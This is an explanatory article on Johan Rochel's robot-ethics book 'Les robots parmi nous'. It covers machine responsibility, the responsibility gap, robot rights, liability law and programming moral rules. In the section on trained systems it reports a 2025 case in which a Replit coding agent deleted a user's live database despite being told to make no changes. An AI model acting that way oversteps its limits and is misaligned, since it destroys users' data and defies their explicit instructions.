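# Johan Rochel's book "Les robots parmi nous" and its ethics of machines

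## What is "Les robots parmi nous", and how was it received?

*Les robots parmi nous: Pour une éthique des machines* ("Robots among us: For an ethics of machines") is a short French-language introduction to robot ethics by the Swiss philosopher and legal scholar Johan Rochel. Robot ethics is a branch of applied ethics concerned with how engineers should design robots, who is responsible for the harm robots do, and where a human should do the job instead. EPFL Press, the academic publisher linked to the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), published the book on 30 June 2022 as a 160-page pocket-sized paperback (12 by 18 centimetres).

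According to the publisher's description, robots are no longer confined to science fiction. They work in factories and in care, and play a part in war and even in love. The description then turns to how people work and live together, and to what makes them human. The publisher presents the book as an accessible guide for designers of robotic systems and for any user who wants to understand the ethical and social stakes. Unlike designers, who can still change the machine, users mostly have to decide how to live with it.

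Rochel covered similar ground more briefly in *L'éthique de la robotique*, a May 2022 factsheet for the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) that directs readers to the book. This account of his argument is based on that factsheet, a debate piece, interviews, academic papers and the publisher's description, not on the book's chapters.

### The author

When the book appeared, Rochel was a researcher at EPFL and co-director of ethix, a Swiss laboratory for the ethics of innovation that he co-founded, according to *Johan Rochel*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances.

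Rochel's earlier work was on migration. He studied philosophy and law in Bern, and between 2010 and 2014 he wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of Fribourg on the normative foundations of the European Union's immigration regime. Weblaw's *Johan Rochel*, an undated academic CV, lists him as leading a course on the ethics of migration in Zurich and lecturing on the ethics of robots at EPFL. His legal training shows in his writing on robots, since the first item on the factsheet's checklist includes the question of who takes responsibility when something goes wrong.

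Robots are one of several subjects he works on. He is now a private lecturer at the University of Zurich, a title for scholars who have completed a habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification for independent university teaching. His habilitation covers international law and legal philosophy. The University of Zurich's *Johan Rochel* lists his habilitation thesis, a study of TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property. Cambridge University Press has announced the thesis for 2026.

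### The SATW project

The factsheet came out of a pilot project on ethics in robotics. Francesco Mondada, a roboticist at EPFL and a member of SATW, led the project, and the academy supported his team in planning, running and promoting it. Rochel wrote the factsheet, which the academy also presents to English-speaking readers as *Ethics in robotics*.

People meet robots more and more often, and the artificial intelligence inside them is improving. People therefore have to decide which robots they want to deal with, how engineers should program them and how society should prepare. According to SATW, public debate about these questions often does not happen, and when it does, the participants argue in clichés and extreme scenarios. The academy was also dissatisfied with the training of future engineers, but the project was meant to help with the public debate by giving people the tools for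 a better discussion.

Rochel partly blames fiction. Films, cartoons and novels have taught audiences to picture robots as near-humans, while the industrial robot that assembles metal parts on a production line has no cultural presence. This helps roboticists because everyone takes an interest in their field, but it also raises expectations so high that a real robot can hardly avoid disappointing people. The factsheet contains no survey or count of press articles to support this diagnosis, so it is best read as the experience of people who work in the field. It does explain why Rochel begins by defining what a robot is.

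### What counts as a robot, and what counts as ethics

Rochel borrows the American roboticist George Bekey's well-known definition of a robot as "a machine, situated in the world, which senses, thinks and acts", then goes through it part by part.

"Machine" is used broadly here for any artefact that performs a task, whatever its material, shape or mechanism, so a robot need not have arms or a face.

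"Situated in the world" means that the machine can exert force on its physical surroundings, for instance by moving about, gripping, pushing or pulling. It can therefore act directly on people's bodies, which for Rochel makes robots a particular kind of entity. The definition excludes purely digital tools because they cannot exert such force.

"Senses, thinks and acts" describes how a robot fulfils the purpose people built it for. It perceives its environment, processes the information, then selects actions and carries them out. Rochel cautiously defines "thinks" as using functions that people usually associate with reflection and intelligence, which does not imply that the robot understands anything.

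A robot vacuum cleaner meets every part of the definition. It is an artefact with a task, it moves itself across a floor, and when it detects a chair leg, it works out a way round and takes it. A bomb-disposal vehicle that an operator steers entirely by remote control does not qualify, although it looks far more like a film robot, because the operator makes all the decisions. Rochel excludes fully remote-controlled machines for this reason, along with automata that only perform a simple movement. A chatbot does not qualify either, because it exerts no force on anything.

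Rochel's definition leaves some cases unclear. Factory robots, which he presents as the real but neglected robots, meet it if they have sensors and adjust their grip to the part in front of them. An older arm that repeats one preset path, whether or not a part is there, is close to the automata he excludes. This case makes little difference to his ethics. The exclusion of software matters more, because several of his questions, such as whether users know what they are dealing with, apply equally to chatbots. He draws that comparison himself.

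In the factsheet, Rochel defines ethics broadly, as systematic reflection on values and on how people implement them in "socio-technical systems", meaning systems with a technical component and a contextual one. A hospital robot, for example, forms such a system together with the ward, the staff, the patients and the hospital's rules. Ethics therefore covers both the code that makes the robot stop in front of a person and the management's decision about which rooms it may enter. This definition is much broader than a list of prohibitions or a committee's verdict on a finished product. Since almost any design decision touches some value, a team also needs a way to identify which choices deserve lengthy discussion.

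### Three themes and a page of questions

Rochel sorts the ethical issues into three themes. The first, *ethics in technology*, concerns the value choices people make while they create, design and build a robot. It covers the robot's autonomy, its ability to follow moral rules, and its design, meaning its shape, covering, voice and interface. He concludes that technological innovation is never neutral, because its makers always pursue some goals and values, whether they state them or not, and are responsible for them.

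The next theme, *social justice*, concerns what happens once robots are in use. Rochel looks at the labour market and at relations between people. He recommends examining fields such as care, education and security separately, since the same robot may raise problems in one field but not in another.

The theme of *narratives* is the most unusual for a text aimed at engineers. It covers the broad stories a society tells about whether robots are competitors or helpers, whether anything remains special about humans, and what would give life meaning if machines did most of the work. Rochel treats these stories as an ethical matter because the language people use already contains a view of reality, and because some of the people telling them have an economic or political interest in them.

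The factsheet condenses all this into a one-page evaluation canvas with nine entries, meant for development teams, politicians and interested citizens. To illustrate its use, suppose a company is building a robot that carries medicines through a nursing home.

The team would first ask whether the robot is autonomous, in what sense, and who takes responsibility if there is a problem. Here the robot picks its own route but the nurses pick the destination, so the team has to agree beforehand who is responsible if a box reaches the wrong room. Next it would ask whether the robot works in a setting where it must respect moral rules, and who set those rules. For example, a software setting that makes the machine wait for a certain time when a resident blocks the corridor reflects somebody's decision to put the resident's pace before the delivery schedule. In the next part of the canvas, the team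 would imagine a catastrophe in which someone diverts the robot from its purpose, such as a manager quietly using the navigation camera to time the nurses' breaks. The last entry under this theme is the robot's appearance. A friendly face and a warm voice might lead a resident with dementia to take the machine for a companion, and a female voice for a serving robot might reinforce a cliché.

Under social justice, the team would ask whether the robot changes how people deal with one another and whether it will operate where human interaction is essential. The second question is difficult in a nursing home, because the medicine round may be the one time in the morning when somebody sits down and talks to a resident, and that won't appear in any technical specification. The team would also have to say whether it has properly consulted and trained the people who will work with the robot, and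 whether anyone has written new job descriptions for those who need them. The narrative entries come last and are mostly about the brochure. The team would ask whether the company's communication feeds a story of robots against humans, and whether it presents the machine as almost human or as a tool in human service.

Rochel intends the themes to be considered as a whole and wants teams to go through them repeatedly. In the example, if the team removed the robot's face after discussing deception, it would have to reconsider how residents will react to a faceless box in the corridor. The canvas has no scores, thresholds or procedure for resolving conflicts between answers, and a team could fill it in honestly and still build a bad robot. But it can bring a decision to light while it is still easy to change, and leave a record of who made it. Some entries also favour particular answers. Rochel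 clearly prefers the robot as tool to the robot as near-human, and a team that disagreed would find little in the canvas to help it argue its case.

### Reception

Public discussion of the book began on radio and television in French-speaking Switzerland. Avis d'expert‧e‧s' *Johan Robert Rochel*, an online archive of academics' appearances in the Swiss public media, includes an interview dated 8 July 2022, eight days after publication. The interview's title quotes him as saying that robots cannot replace human contact. The archive's summary, Avis d'expert‧e‧s' *Johan Rochel*, adds his view that machines should be kept out of certain places altogether.

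Rochel appeared again on 28 September 2022, with the lawyer Sylvain Métille of the University of Lausanne, to discuss robots in daily life and the responsibilities that come with them. Seven years earlier, in *Le moment est venu de reconnaître un statut juridique aux robots*, Métille and Guyot (2015) had called for a legal status for robots, arguing that the existing liability rules are fairly adequate only as long as a robot merely executes orders like a machine. Rochel, by contrast, holds that the usual categories of responsibility still work and that a human being must always be answerable.

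Rochel had already discussed the place of robots in society on the same broadcaster in January 2020, alongside Xavier Oberson of the University of Geneva. It is therefore hard to know how much of the attention in 2022 was due to the book and how much to journalists already knowing him as an expert.

The Swiss research magazine *Horizons* also invited Rochel to a written debate with Manuela Lenzen, a science journalist at the University of Bielefeld and the author of a German introduction to artificial intelligence. They took opposite sides on whether robots can learn to behave morally. The magazine introduced Rochel as the author of *Les robots parmi nous*. Lenzen's contribution is the closest thing to a published criticism, but she argues against artificial morality in general and does not discuss the book.

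The traceable coverage consists of such interviews and invitations, not critical reviews. Searches for a review in *Le Temps* and *Le Nouvelliste*, two newspapers in French-speaking Switzerland, found none. Short introductory books in small language markets often go unreviewed, so this is little evidence of the book's quality. But most of what the public heard about the argument came from Rochel himself, and serious objections have to come from the wider literature on robots and responsibility.

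### The EPFL course and videos

Rochel followed up the factsheet's complaint about the training of engineers in his own teaching. In autumn 2023 he began a new EPFL course on the ethics and law of artificial intelligence, part of the master's programme in digital humanities but open to master's students from other fields. More than 80 students from at least five programmes enrolled, he says in an EPFL interview, *I want to give students a toolbox for identifying ethical issues* (2024). In a weekly 45-minute exercise session, they applied the analytical frameworks from the lectures to real cases. He had to limit the time for discussion, because students could have debated a subject like the control of autonomous weapons for hours.

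The subject had widened from robots to AI in general, including the purely digital systems that Bekey's definition leaves out, but the central message was the same as in the factsheet. Rochel tells his students that ethics is already present in the choices and trade-offs people make when they design a chatbot, rather than being added from outside. He aims to help students recognise those steps as ethical and do better what they already do.

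Four videos of about eight minutes each followed in March 2024, with a grant from EPFL and drawings by Adrien Miqueu, a teaching assistant and illustrator. They are modelled on the work of scientific YouTubers and have a deliberately offbeat tone. Rochel imagined something like a Netflix of the humanities, and the videos were meant to preserve some of the knowledge in EPFL's humanities programme, which has around 150 courses and loses much of that knowledge whenever a teacher leaves.

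His evidence of success is early and self-reported. He cites good interim feedback on the course and positive reactions to the videos two months after their release. He acknowledges that students who choose a course on AI ethics are already motivated and know a lot about the issues, and that the hard part is reaching the others. Swiss public media have continued to call on him, once about whether the first of May is still worth celebrating in 2024, and on 26 November 2025 as a researcher in the law and ethics of innovation.

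## Can a robot be responsible for what it does?

Rochel's answer is no, and he gets there by way of the word "autonomous", which engineers and ethicists use in different senses. His argument in the SATW factsheet has six steps:

1. Engineers call a robot autonomous when it can choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. Rochel takes this from the robotics standards of ISO, the international standards body. They define autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks without human intervention, going by the machine's current state and what it senses.
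2. Ethicists ask for more. A being that is autonomous in their sense can also set its own goals and revise them. They often link this capacity to self-awareness, because people can reconsider what they want only if they are aware of their own desires and values.
3. A robot can choose means, but it cannot set or revise its goals. It carries out what others have chosen, and it does not know that it exists as a robot.
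4. A being that cannot set its own goals cannot be responsible for what it does.
5. A robot can therefore cause an event, but it is not a moral agent.
6. A human being must therefore always be responsible.

Better artificial intelligence does not weaken this argument. Rochel expects AI to make robots more and more autonomous in the engineer's sense by improving how they choose and apply means to an end. But a linen robot that finds a quicker route to the laundry still does not judge whether the linen should go there.

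Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish causal from moral responsibility with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly got in her eye, she caused the deaths, but people would not normally condemn her. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, so others may rightly blame or punish her. Lauwaert and Oimann add role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Rochel holds that a robot can be responsible only in the causal sense.

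Rochel's argument depends mainly on the premise that responsibility requires goals of one's own, and he offers little defence of it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a machine with a sufficiently complex functional organisation could in principle be a moral agent. The other denies that current systems qualify, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Rochel belongs to the second camp, as does *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which argues that responsibility requires an agent capable of making commitments, and that a language model cannot make them because it only generates one probable word after another.

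### A care robot injures a patient

Suppose a hospital robot carrying linen knocks over a patient, who breaks a hip. Rochel divides responsibility according to what each party contributed. Designers make the basic choices about what a robot can do, so they answer for it if they let the robot pass open doors at full speed. The manufacturer answers for production faults, such as a badly wired bumper sensor. The user answers for misuse, such as the hospital sending the robot down a corridor that the manual rules out, or a nurse hanging a blanket over the sensor. Several of these faults may have contributed to the same accident.

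Lawyers already reason in much the same way. In a 2015 article on the website of Lexing, a network of technology lawyers, Maxime Chollet explained that a surgeon or the surgeon's employer would answer for the faulty use of a surgical robot. The hospital might be liable for poor maintenance, and the seller, importer or manufacturer for an original defect. In its 2022 brochure *Les robots à la lumière de l’évaluation des choix technologiques*, TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, is less confident about who would be responsible if a hospital robot knocked over a patient. Several companies usually build a robot's parts, and even if the machine works perfectly, it may be hard to tell whether the supplier's staff, the hospital's technicians or the nurses made the mistake.

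The case gets harder if the robot learns. Suppose it has learned over several months that cutting the corner beside a bathroom door saves time, and one morning a patient steps out. The sensor works, the staff followed the manual, and nobody programmed the robot to cut that corner. Rochel acknowledges that such robots are a major challenge, because it is difficult to reconstruct how they developed and so to explain their present behaviour. He still thinks that people can settle responsibility with the usual categories.

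He does not spell out how, but the example suggests a way. Investigators can ask whether the designers were careless to let a robot keep learning around frail people, whether the manufacturer tested what it might learn, and whether the hospital ignored earlier near-misses. Most of the relevant decisions would have been made months before the collision.

To keep robots under human control, Rochel wants designers to limit them with clear rules of behaviour, since a robot that is free to choose any means to its goal may choose a bad one. In the hospital, designers could fix a minimum distance from doorways that the robot cannot change through learning. In his debate with Lenzen, Rochel calls for robots whose behaviour people can explain and predict, based on choices of rules that the team has documented and can justify. After an accident, the documentation would also show who chose the distance.

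### The responsibility gap

Even if Rochel is right about what robots lack, it does not follow that a human is always responsible for what they do. Lightning that burns down a barn is not a moral agent, and usually nobody else is to blame either. Some philosophers think learning machines can cause harms that nobody can fairly be held responsible for, even though people built and sold the machines. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

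Matthias starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, and operators accept responsibility for that when they switch it on. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. If it burns the house down during normal use, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

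This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that tries different ways of walking, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

Matthias attributes such cases to a gradual loss of control. The author of a conventional program can inspect every line of it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its maker has to infer it from tests. With reinforcement learning, the machine continues to learn by trial and error after the tests, so errors are part of the process. Matthias also rejects the reply that the machine nearly always works, because that does not settle who is responsible when it fails.

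Rochel's rules of behaviour reduce this problem but don't remove it. A ban on galloping indoors would have protected the child, but whoever wrote it would have had to foresee that the robot might gallop. A speed limit is better because it also covers gaits that nobody has foreseen, though a slow robot can still trip someone on the stairs.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, finds a similar gap in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted some risk, as with artillery shells that may land off target, but the weapon chose this target itself. Punishing the machine makes no sense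 unless it can suffer. Since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be wrong. He likens them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but do not fully understand the moral meaning of what they do.

Rochel has a better answer to Sparrow than to Matthias. The aircraft in Sparrow's example has something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them. Rochel denies that robots have goals of their own, and Sparrow himself accepts that weapons without this stronger autonomy raise no new problem of responsibility. Matthias assumes much less autonomy. His robot dog does not revise its goals and only finds an unforeseen way to achieve one of them. This is autonomy in the engineer's sense, which Rochel agrees robots can have.

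### Replies to the gap

Matthias partly replies to this in a footnote to his own paper. The manufacturer of a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor may not be responsible for that particular failure, he writes, but might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar point about duties. Because nobody can predict exactly what an autonomous system will decide, its developers have to think even harder than other designers about what might go wrong, and if they neglect this duty, others may blame them. This reasoning covers many cases, including that of the robot dog. Even without foreseeing the gallop, its makers could have foreseen that a machine experimenting with its gait in a small flat might hit a child.

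Lauwaert and Oimann also distinguish the gap from the "problem of many hands", in which people are to blame for a harm, but so many contributed that it is hard to divide the blame among them. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, a crew member had left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. The hospital robot in TA-SWISS's example looks like such a case.

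Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must answer for what military robots do. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, so that victims would know whom to hold to account. That person might still be blamed for something nobody could control, which Sparrow considers unfair, but having volunteered makes it less unfair.

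John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it. Society already tolerates some harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias gives the example of a technician losing a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, in which case the public bears the cost.

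These replies narrow the gap, but they do not show that a human is always responsible, as Rochel claims. If everybody took proper care and the patient still broke a hip, nobody deserves blame, and a human can be "responsible" only in the sense of having to explain what happened and help put it right. Rochel's last step, naming that person before switching on the robot, is a sensible rule for organisations, but it does not follow from the robot's lack of self-awareness.

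Holding someone responsible also requires the power to enforce that judgment. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Do designers decide what a trained system does?

Rochel writes that a robot cannot be a moral agent as long as its designers' choices predetermine its decisions, including the autonomous ones. Taken strictly, this condition already fails for the learning lift, since its manufacturer could not have predicted where it would wait on a given afternoon. It fails more obviously for large language models, whose developers choose the training data and method but not each sentence the model produces. In a looser sense, designers still determine a great deal, because they decide what a system learns from and what it can access.

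AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with other software, are a good test of the condition. Most are not robots by Rochel's definition, but they raise the same question of who decided what they do. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database. Nobody at Replit had chosen this deletion and Lemkin had forbidden it, so no human choice predetermined it in the strict sense.

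But it was not hard to work out who should answer for the deletion, and doing so required no theory of machine agency. The agent could delete the data because Replit's product gave it access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. In Rochel's terms, the fault lay in a designer's basic choice about what the machine could do.

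*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result by tracing the chain of causes. The language model only recommends an action, and the agent software around it determines whether and how to carry it out, so that software is causally responsible for accepting a bad recommendation. Software normally has a maker, so we can then ask whether the people who wrote and deployed it are morally responsible.

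*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) is more pessimistic. No user, developer, deployer or third party fully controls an agent, whose behaviour may depend on its standing instructions, the user's request, the model's output and tools all at once. An agent might therefore commit a crime for which no one is responsible. The Replit case was easy by comparison, because one company sold the whole product and Lemkin recovered his data. It would have been much harder if he had assembled the agent himself from one company's model, another's tools and a script he found online.

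Rochel's distinction between means and goals is also less clear for agents than for a linen robot. An agent may break a task into smaller goals, drop one that does not work and set itself another. But a person usually still sets the overall task, so this remains closer to the engineer's sense of autonomy.

A machine does not become a moral agent just because its designers did not predetermine its decisions. A roulette wheel is unpredictable too, and Sparrow notes that randomness alone gives a machine no claim to autonomy. Rochel can therefore still argue that robots are not moral agents because they lack self-awareness and goals of their own. But he can no longer automatically attribute a robot's decision to its designers, and has to ask instead whether they took proper care.

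### Could people owe a robot anything?

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can be responsible for anything. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Rochel denies that robots are agents but does not argue about whether they are patients, so his argument leaves open whether people may treat them however they like. His remark that robots lack self-awareness is relevant but does not settle the question, since many people think that a mouse's pain matters without supposing that the mouse is self-aware.

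*Les revendications de droits pour les robots* (Corval, 2023) surveys the arguments for robot rights. In one of them, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza start from the premise that two beings deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. They argue that some artificial intelligences would not differ from humans in any relevant way and would therefore deserve similar consideration. It is difficult to show that any actual machine meets this condition. According to TA-SWISS, many ethicists deny robots all rights because they think moral rights depend on consciousness or the ability to feel or suffer, which robots do not have.

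Other arguments do not depend on what goes on inside the machine. The researcher Kate Darling would protect some lifelike robots by law for people's sake, because people who get used to abusing them may become crueller to living beings. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals. By Darling's reasoning, humans have duties concerning robots even if robots have no rights.

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that a being's moral status depends on how people relate to it, and not only on properties such as consciousness that someone must first detect. Coeckelbergh's *Robot Ethics* (2022), a short introduction like Rochel's, examines how people ascribe moral status and uses robots to think about humans. This view is attractive partly because people do decide how to treat animals and each other without first solving the problem of consciousness. But people can become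 attached to almost anything. TA-SWISS recalls that American soldiers in Iraq buried a mine-clearing robot called Boomer with military honours. The soldiers' grief is a good reason to treat them with respect, but it is weak evidence that the robot had interests.

Legal personality, the capacity to have rights and duties in law, is a separate matter. Companies have it, though nobody thinks they feel pain. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament proposed in a resolution that the EU consider a specific legal status for robots. Corval notes that the proposal was never adopted.

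Métille and Guyot proposed a legal status for Switzerland under which a robot would still be property. Its owner would register it before letting it into open spaces, much as people register a car, and would have to insure it. The insurance would pay for any damage, and the robot's own liability would be limited to the insured sum.

The comparison with cars weakens this proposal, because cars have number plates and compulsory insurance without being legal persons. A legislator could require both for robots without changing their legal status. A cap on liability could also protect the company that built the machine while leaving a badly injured patient short of money. UP Magazine, a French publication, calls legal personality for robots premature and compares today's machines to sophisticated puppets. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Lauwaert and Oimann cite, insists that robots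 are only tools.

The case for legal personality is strongest for machines without an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can grant for practical reasons, without first deciding whether the machine is conscious. It points out that an autonomous agent may have no human operator, and that responsibility may then become too diffuse to have any force. Registration through an owner would not help with such a machine. The hospital robot is different, because the hospital has bought it and can switch it off.

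### Liability law

Courts can order someone to pay compensation without finding anyone morally at fault, so the law can close part of the responsibility gap. Under the Swiss rules that Métille and Guyot describe, a robot is a movable thing. Its user or owner is liable for the damage it causes, and the manufacturer or seller may be liable if the robot was defective.

These rules are poorly suited to robots that learn. A manufacturer can escape product liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the robot went on the market, and a robot that learns on the job may become dangerous much later. TA-SWISS reports that some experts therefore suggest borrowing the rule for animals. Under article 56 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, an animal's keeper is liable for the damage it does unless the keeper can prove having taken all due care. Métille and Guyot doubt this would work, because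 keepers are legally expected to hold an animal under constant control, while people buy robots so that the machines can act alone. Even if courts adopted the rule, a hospital that had supervised its linen robot properly would owe the patient nothing.

In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and requires courts to consider a product's ability to go on learning after its sale. Manufacturers can no longer avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared after the product went on the market if the defect comes from software or updates under their control. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

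The directive still requires a defect, so it does not cover an injury from a robot that was as safe as people were entitled to expect. It also does not bind Switzerland, which is not a member of the EU and has its own product liability act. The patient in a Swiss hospital could not rely on the new rules, even if the robot's manufacturer must follow them when it sells the same model in Germany.

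## Can a robot be made to follow moral rules?

Rochel thinks a robot can be made to follow moral rules, in a limited sense. In the SATW factsheet, he writes that a robot can act morally if people program it to, although it only carries out its code and does not understand what it is doing as a human would. This is consistent with his view that robots are not moral agents, because a machine can follow a rule without being answerable for it. People have to supply the rules, and Rochel's main claim about these people is that they already make moral choices, whether or not they notice.

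### Ethics is already there

In his debate with Lenzen, Rochel objects to the common demand that somebody should integrate ethics into technology. He argues that teams already weigh interests and make strategic choices based on goals and values when they design a machine, manufacture it and present it to the public. The remaining task, as he also tells his EPFL students, is to spell out the ethical choices already made.

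A robot lawnmower is a simple example. If a team sets it to run at night by default so that the family can use the garden during the day, that choice also puts hedgehogs at risk, because they come out after dark. The team may not have thought of the timer as a moral matter.

The claim is hard to deny, partly because Rochel defines ethics so broadly. For the same reason, it is little help in judging whether the choices were good, and people who want to "add ethics" to a product usually mean that somebody should have chosen better. But Rochel's framing is useful in practice because engineers can't then say that ethics was another department's job.

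### The three-part challenge

Rochel considers the robot's behaviour the most important of these choices. He argues that a robot working close to people must be able to respect certain rules. To make this possible, the team has to choose a general ethical approach, define rules that people can agree on, and make sure the machine can technically obey them. His example is robots in conflict zones, which must at the very least respect the law of war. He gives little detail, but one such case would be an armed robot guarding a road when a gunman fires at it from a house where a family is sheltering.

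Rochel mentions two general approaches, an ethics of consequences and an ethics of duties. An ethics of consequences judges an act by its results. The robot would compare the likely results of firing and of holding back, and it might fire if the gunman would otherwise kill more people than the shot endangers. An ethics of duties holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever the results. The robot could then never aim at the family, even if doing so would end the battle and save lives. The law of war draws on both approaches, so a team that programs it can't simply pick one. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians works like a duty, while the rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

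The next task is to define the rules. According to Rochel, people can only discuss this context by context, treating care robots separately from autonomous weapons. Even for war, which looks like the easier case because states have already negotiated the rules, somebody has to turn those rules into something a machine can calculate. The rule of proportionality, for example, forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, but two officers looking at the same house may disagree about what is excessive, and the treaties contain no method for calculating it. The law is also only Rochel's minimum, so the team could agree on a stricter rule, such as requiring a human to confirm the target before the robot fires at a building.

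Even if people agree on the moral rules a robot should follow, the robot may not be able to follow them. It has to identify the relevant consequences, evaluate them and act accordingly. Rochel asks how anyone can be sure that it takes the right information into account. In May 2022, he called this problem crucial and still unsolved.

Rochel describes the problem in terms of consequences, but it also arises in an ethics of duties. A robot cannot obey a ban on attacking civilians unless it can tell a civilian from a fighter, perhaps through smoke, when the civilian is carrying a spade. If it can't do this reliably, the team has to replace the ban with a cruder rule that it can follow, such as firing only at incoming missiles. Rochel lists the technical part last, but in practice the rules worth discussing would often depend on it.

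### The debate with Manuela Lenzen

The *Horizons* debate appeared after the book's publication in June 2022. In it, Rochel demands predictable robots with documented rules, without assuming that the rules are simply true or false. He also calls for roboticists and ethicists to work together more closely.

Lenzen starts with Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose robots must not injure a human being or let one come to harm. In his stories, Asimov repeatedly tested whether such laws were enough and concluded that morality is too complex to sum up in rules.

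She then considers whether machines could learn morality from large amounts of data, as they learn to classify images. Some algorithms have learned that killing time is acceptable and killing people is not. But she thinks they don't understand what these statements mean, because understanding human sentences takes a good deal of common sense. She compares them to the gods in the legend of King Midas, who granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold so literally that his food turned to gold too. Close human supervision and retraining can keep such systems from going wrong, but she considers them a weak substitute for a moral compass. She also expects a learned morality to resemble the output of large language models, which she thinks sounds good but is often banal and sometimes completely wrong.

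Much of what Lenzen says is compatible with Rochel's position. Both regard robots as tools, and Rochel agrees that robots don't understand what they do. He also wants separate rules for each context rather than a handful of laws for all robots. He can answer Lenzen's objection that a robot lacks a moral compass by saying that he only asked for predictable behaviour.

Understanding still matters to his argument, because a machine without common sense will sometimes misapply a good rule. In Lenzen's Midas example, the wish was clear and the gods carried it out exactly, but Midas did not want the result. Rochel's documentation would help people find out afterwards which rule had failed, but it would not prevent the failure.

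Rochel and Lenzen disagree about what happens once a robot can follow some moral rules. Rochel thinks robots should not be used near people at all unless they have this ability. Lenzen fears that a machine that seems moral deceives people about what it is, and may tempt them to use it in situations it cannot handle, where it could do great damage. Both could be right, since an army might refuse to buy a robot until it passed a test on the law of war, then trust it far too much because it had passed. Which effect is stronger depends on how buyers behave, and neither Rochel nor Lenzen offers evidence on that.

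### Choices inside a learning system

Rochel's demand for documented rules seems to suit a robot whose programmers write its rules line by line, but Lenzen's doubts are mostly about systems that learn from data. Rochel had already dealt with such systems in *Getting into the engine room* (2020), a paper on machine learning that he wrote with Florian Evéquoz of the HES-SO University of Applied Sciences in Sierre. They argue that engineers make ethical decisions in every phase of building such systems. In the paper, they count a question as ethical if someone has to choose between options, may have to justify the choice, and relies on values in doing so.

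In the first phase, engineers select and prepare the data. They have to define categories, and even the boundaries of "human being" are disputed at the beginning and end of life. They may replace a missing value with the average of the neighbouring values or drop the whole category. If they merge two databases by name, they may treat two people as one. They also have to decide what counts as bias, because a statistical difference is a problem only when measured against some standard. For example, men and women may have different accident records, which a car insurer could find useful for setting prices. EU law has settled this choice for engineers by prohibiting pricing based on sex since 2012.

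Engineers then choose and configure the algorithmic tools, usually looking for the most efficient one. Rochel and Evéquoz point out that one tool may be the fastest while another uses the least energy, so calling a tool the most efficient involves an unstated decision about which resource matters. Some techniques also produce very good results that are hard to explain. This complicates Rochel's later call for explainable robots, because a team may have to give up some accuracy to build them.

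The last phase is fine-tuning, in which engineers interpret interim results and change the tool, its settings or the data until the results are good enough. Under time pressure they may read too much into a correlation, or fit the model to noise. They also have to tell the project leader what the system cannot do. Rochel and Evéquoz think this duty grows with what the engineer knows about how others will use the work, and is especially strong if the system will make automatic decisions about people.

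Rochel and Evéquoz use the example of a spam filter to show how a technical setting can contain a value. A filter can mistake a genuine message for spam or let spam into the inbox, and a widely used measure of performance gives both mistakes the same weight. Suppose that out of a thousand messages, one filter hides one genuine message and lets through 20 pieces of spam, while another hides ten genuine messages and lets through five. The second filter scores better on this measure because it makes 15 mistakes and the first makes 21. But most people would prefer the first, because deleting spam takes a moment and one of the ten hidden messages may be a job offer. Rochel and Evéquoz agree that a spam filter should above all avoid hiding genuine mail.

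The same setting has far more serious consequences in the robot guarding the road, where it determines how much certainty is required before the software classifies a person as a fighter. A low threshold puts civilians at risk, while a high one puts the soldiers behind the robot at risk. Whoever sets the number is deciding how to divide the danger between civilians and soldiers, even though it would look like any other parameter in the code.

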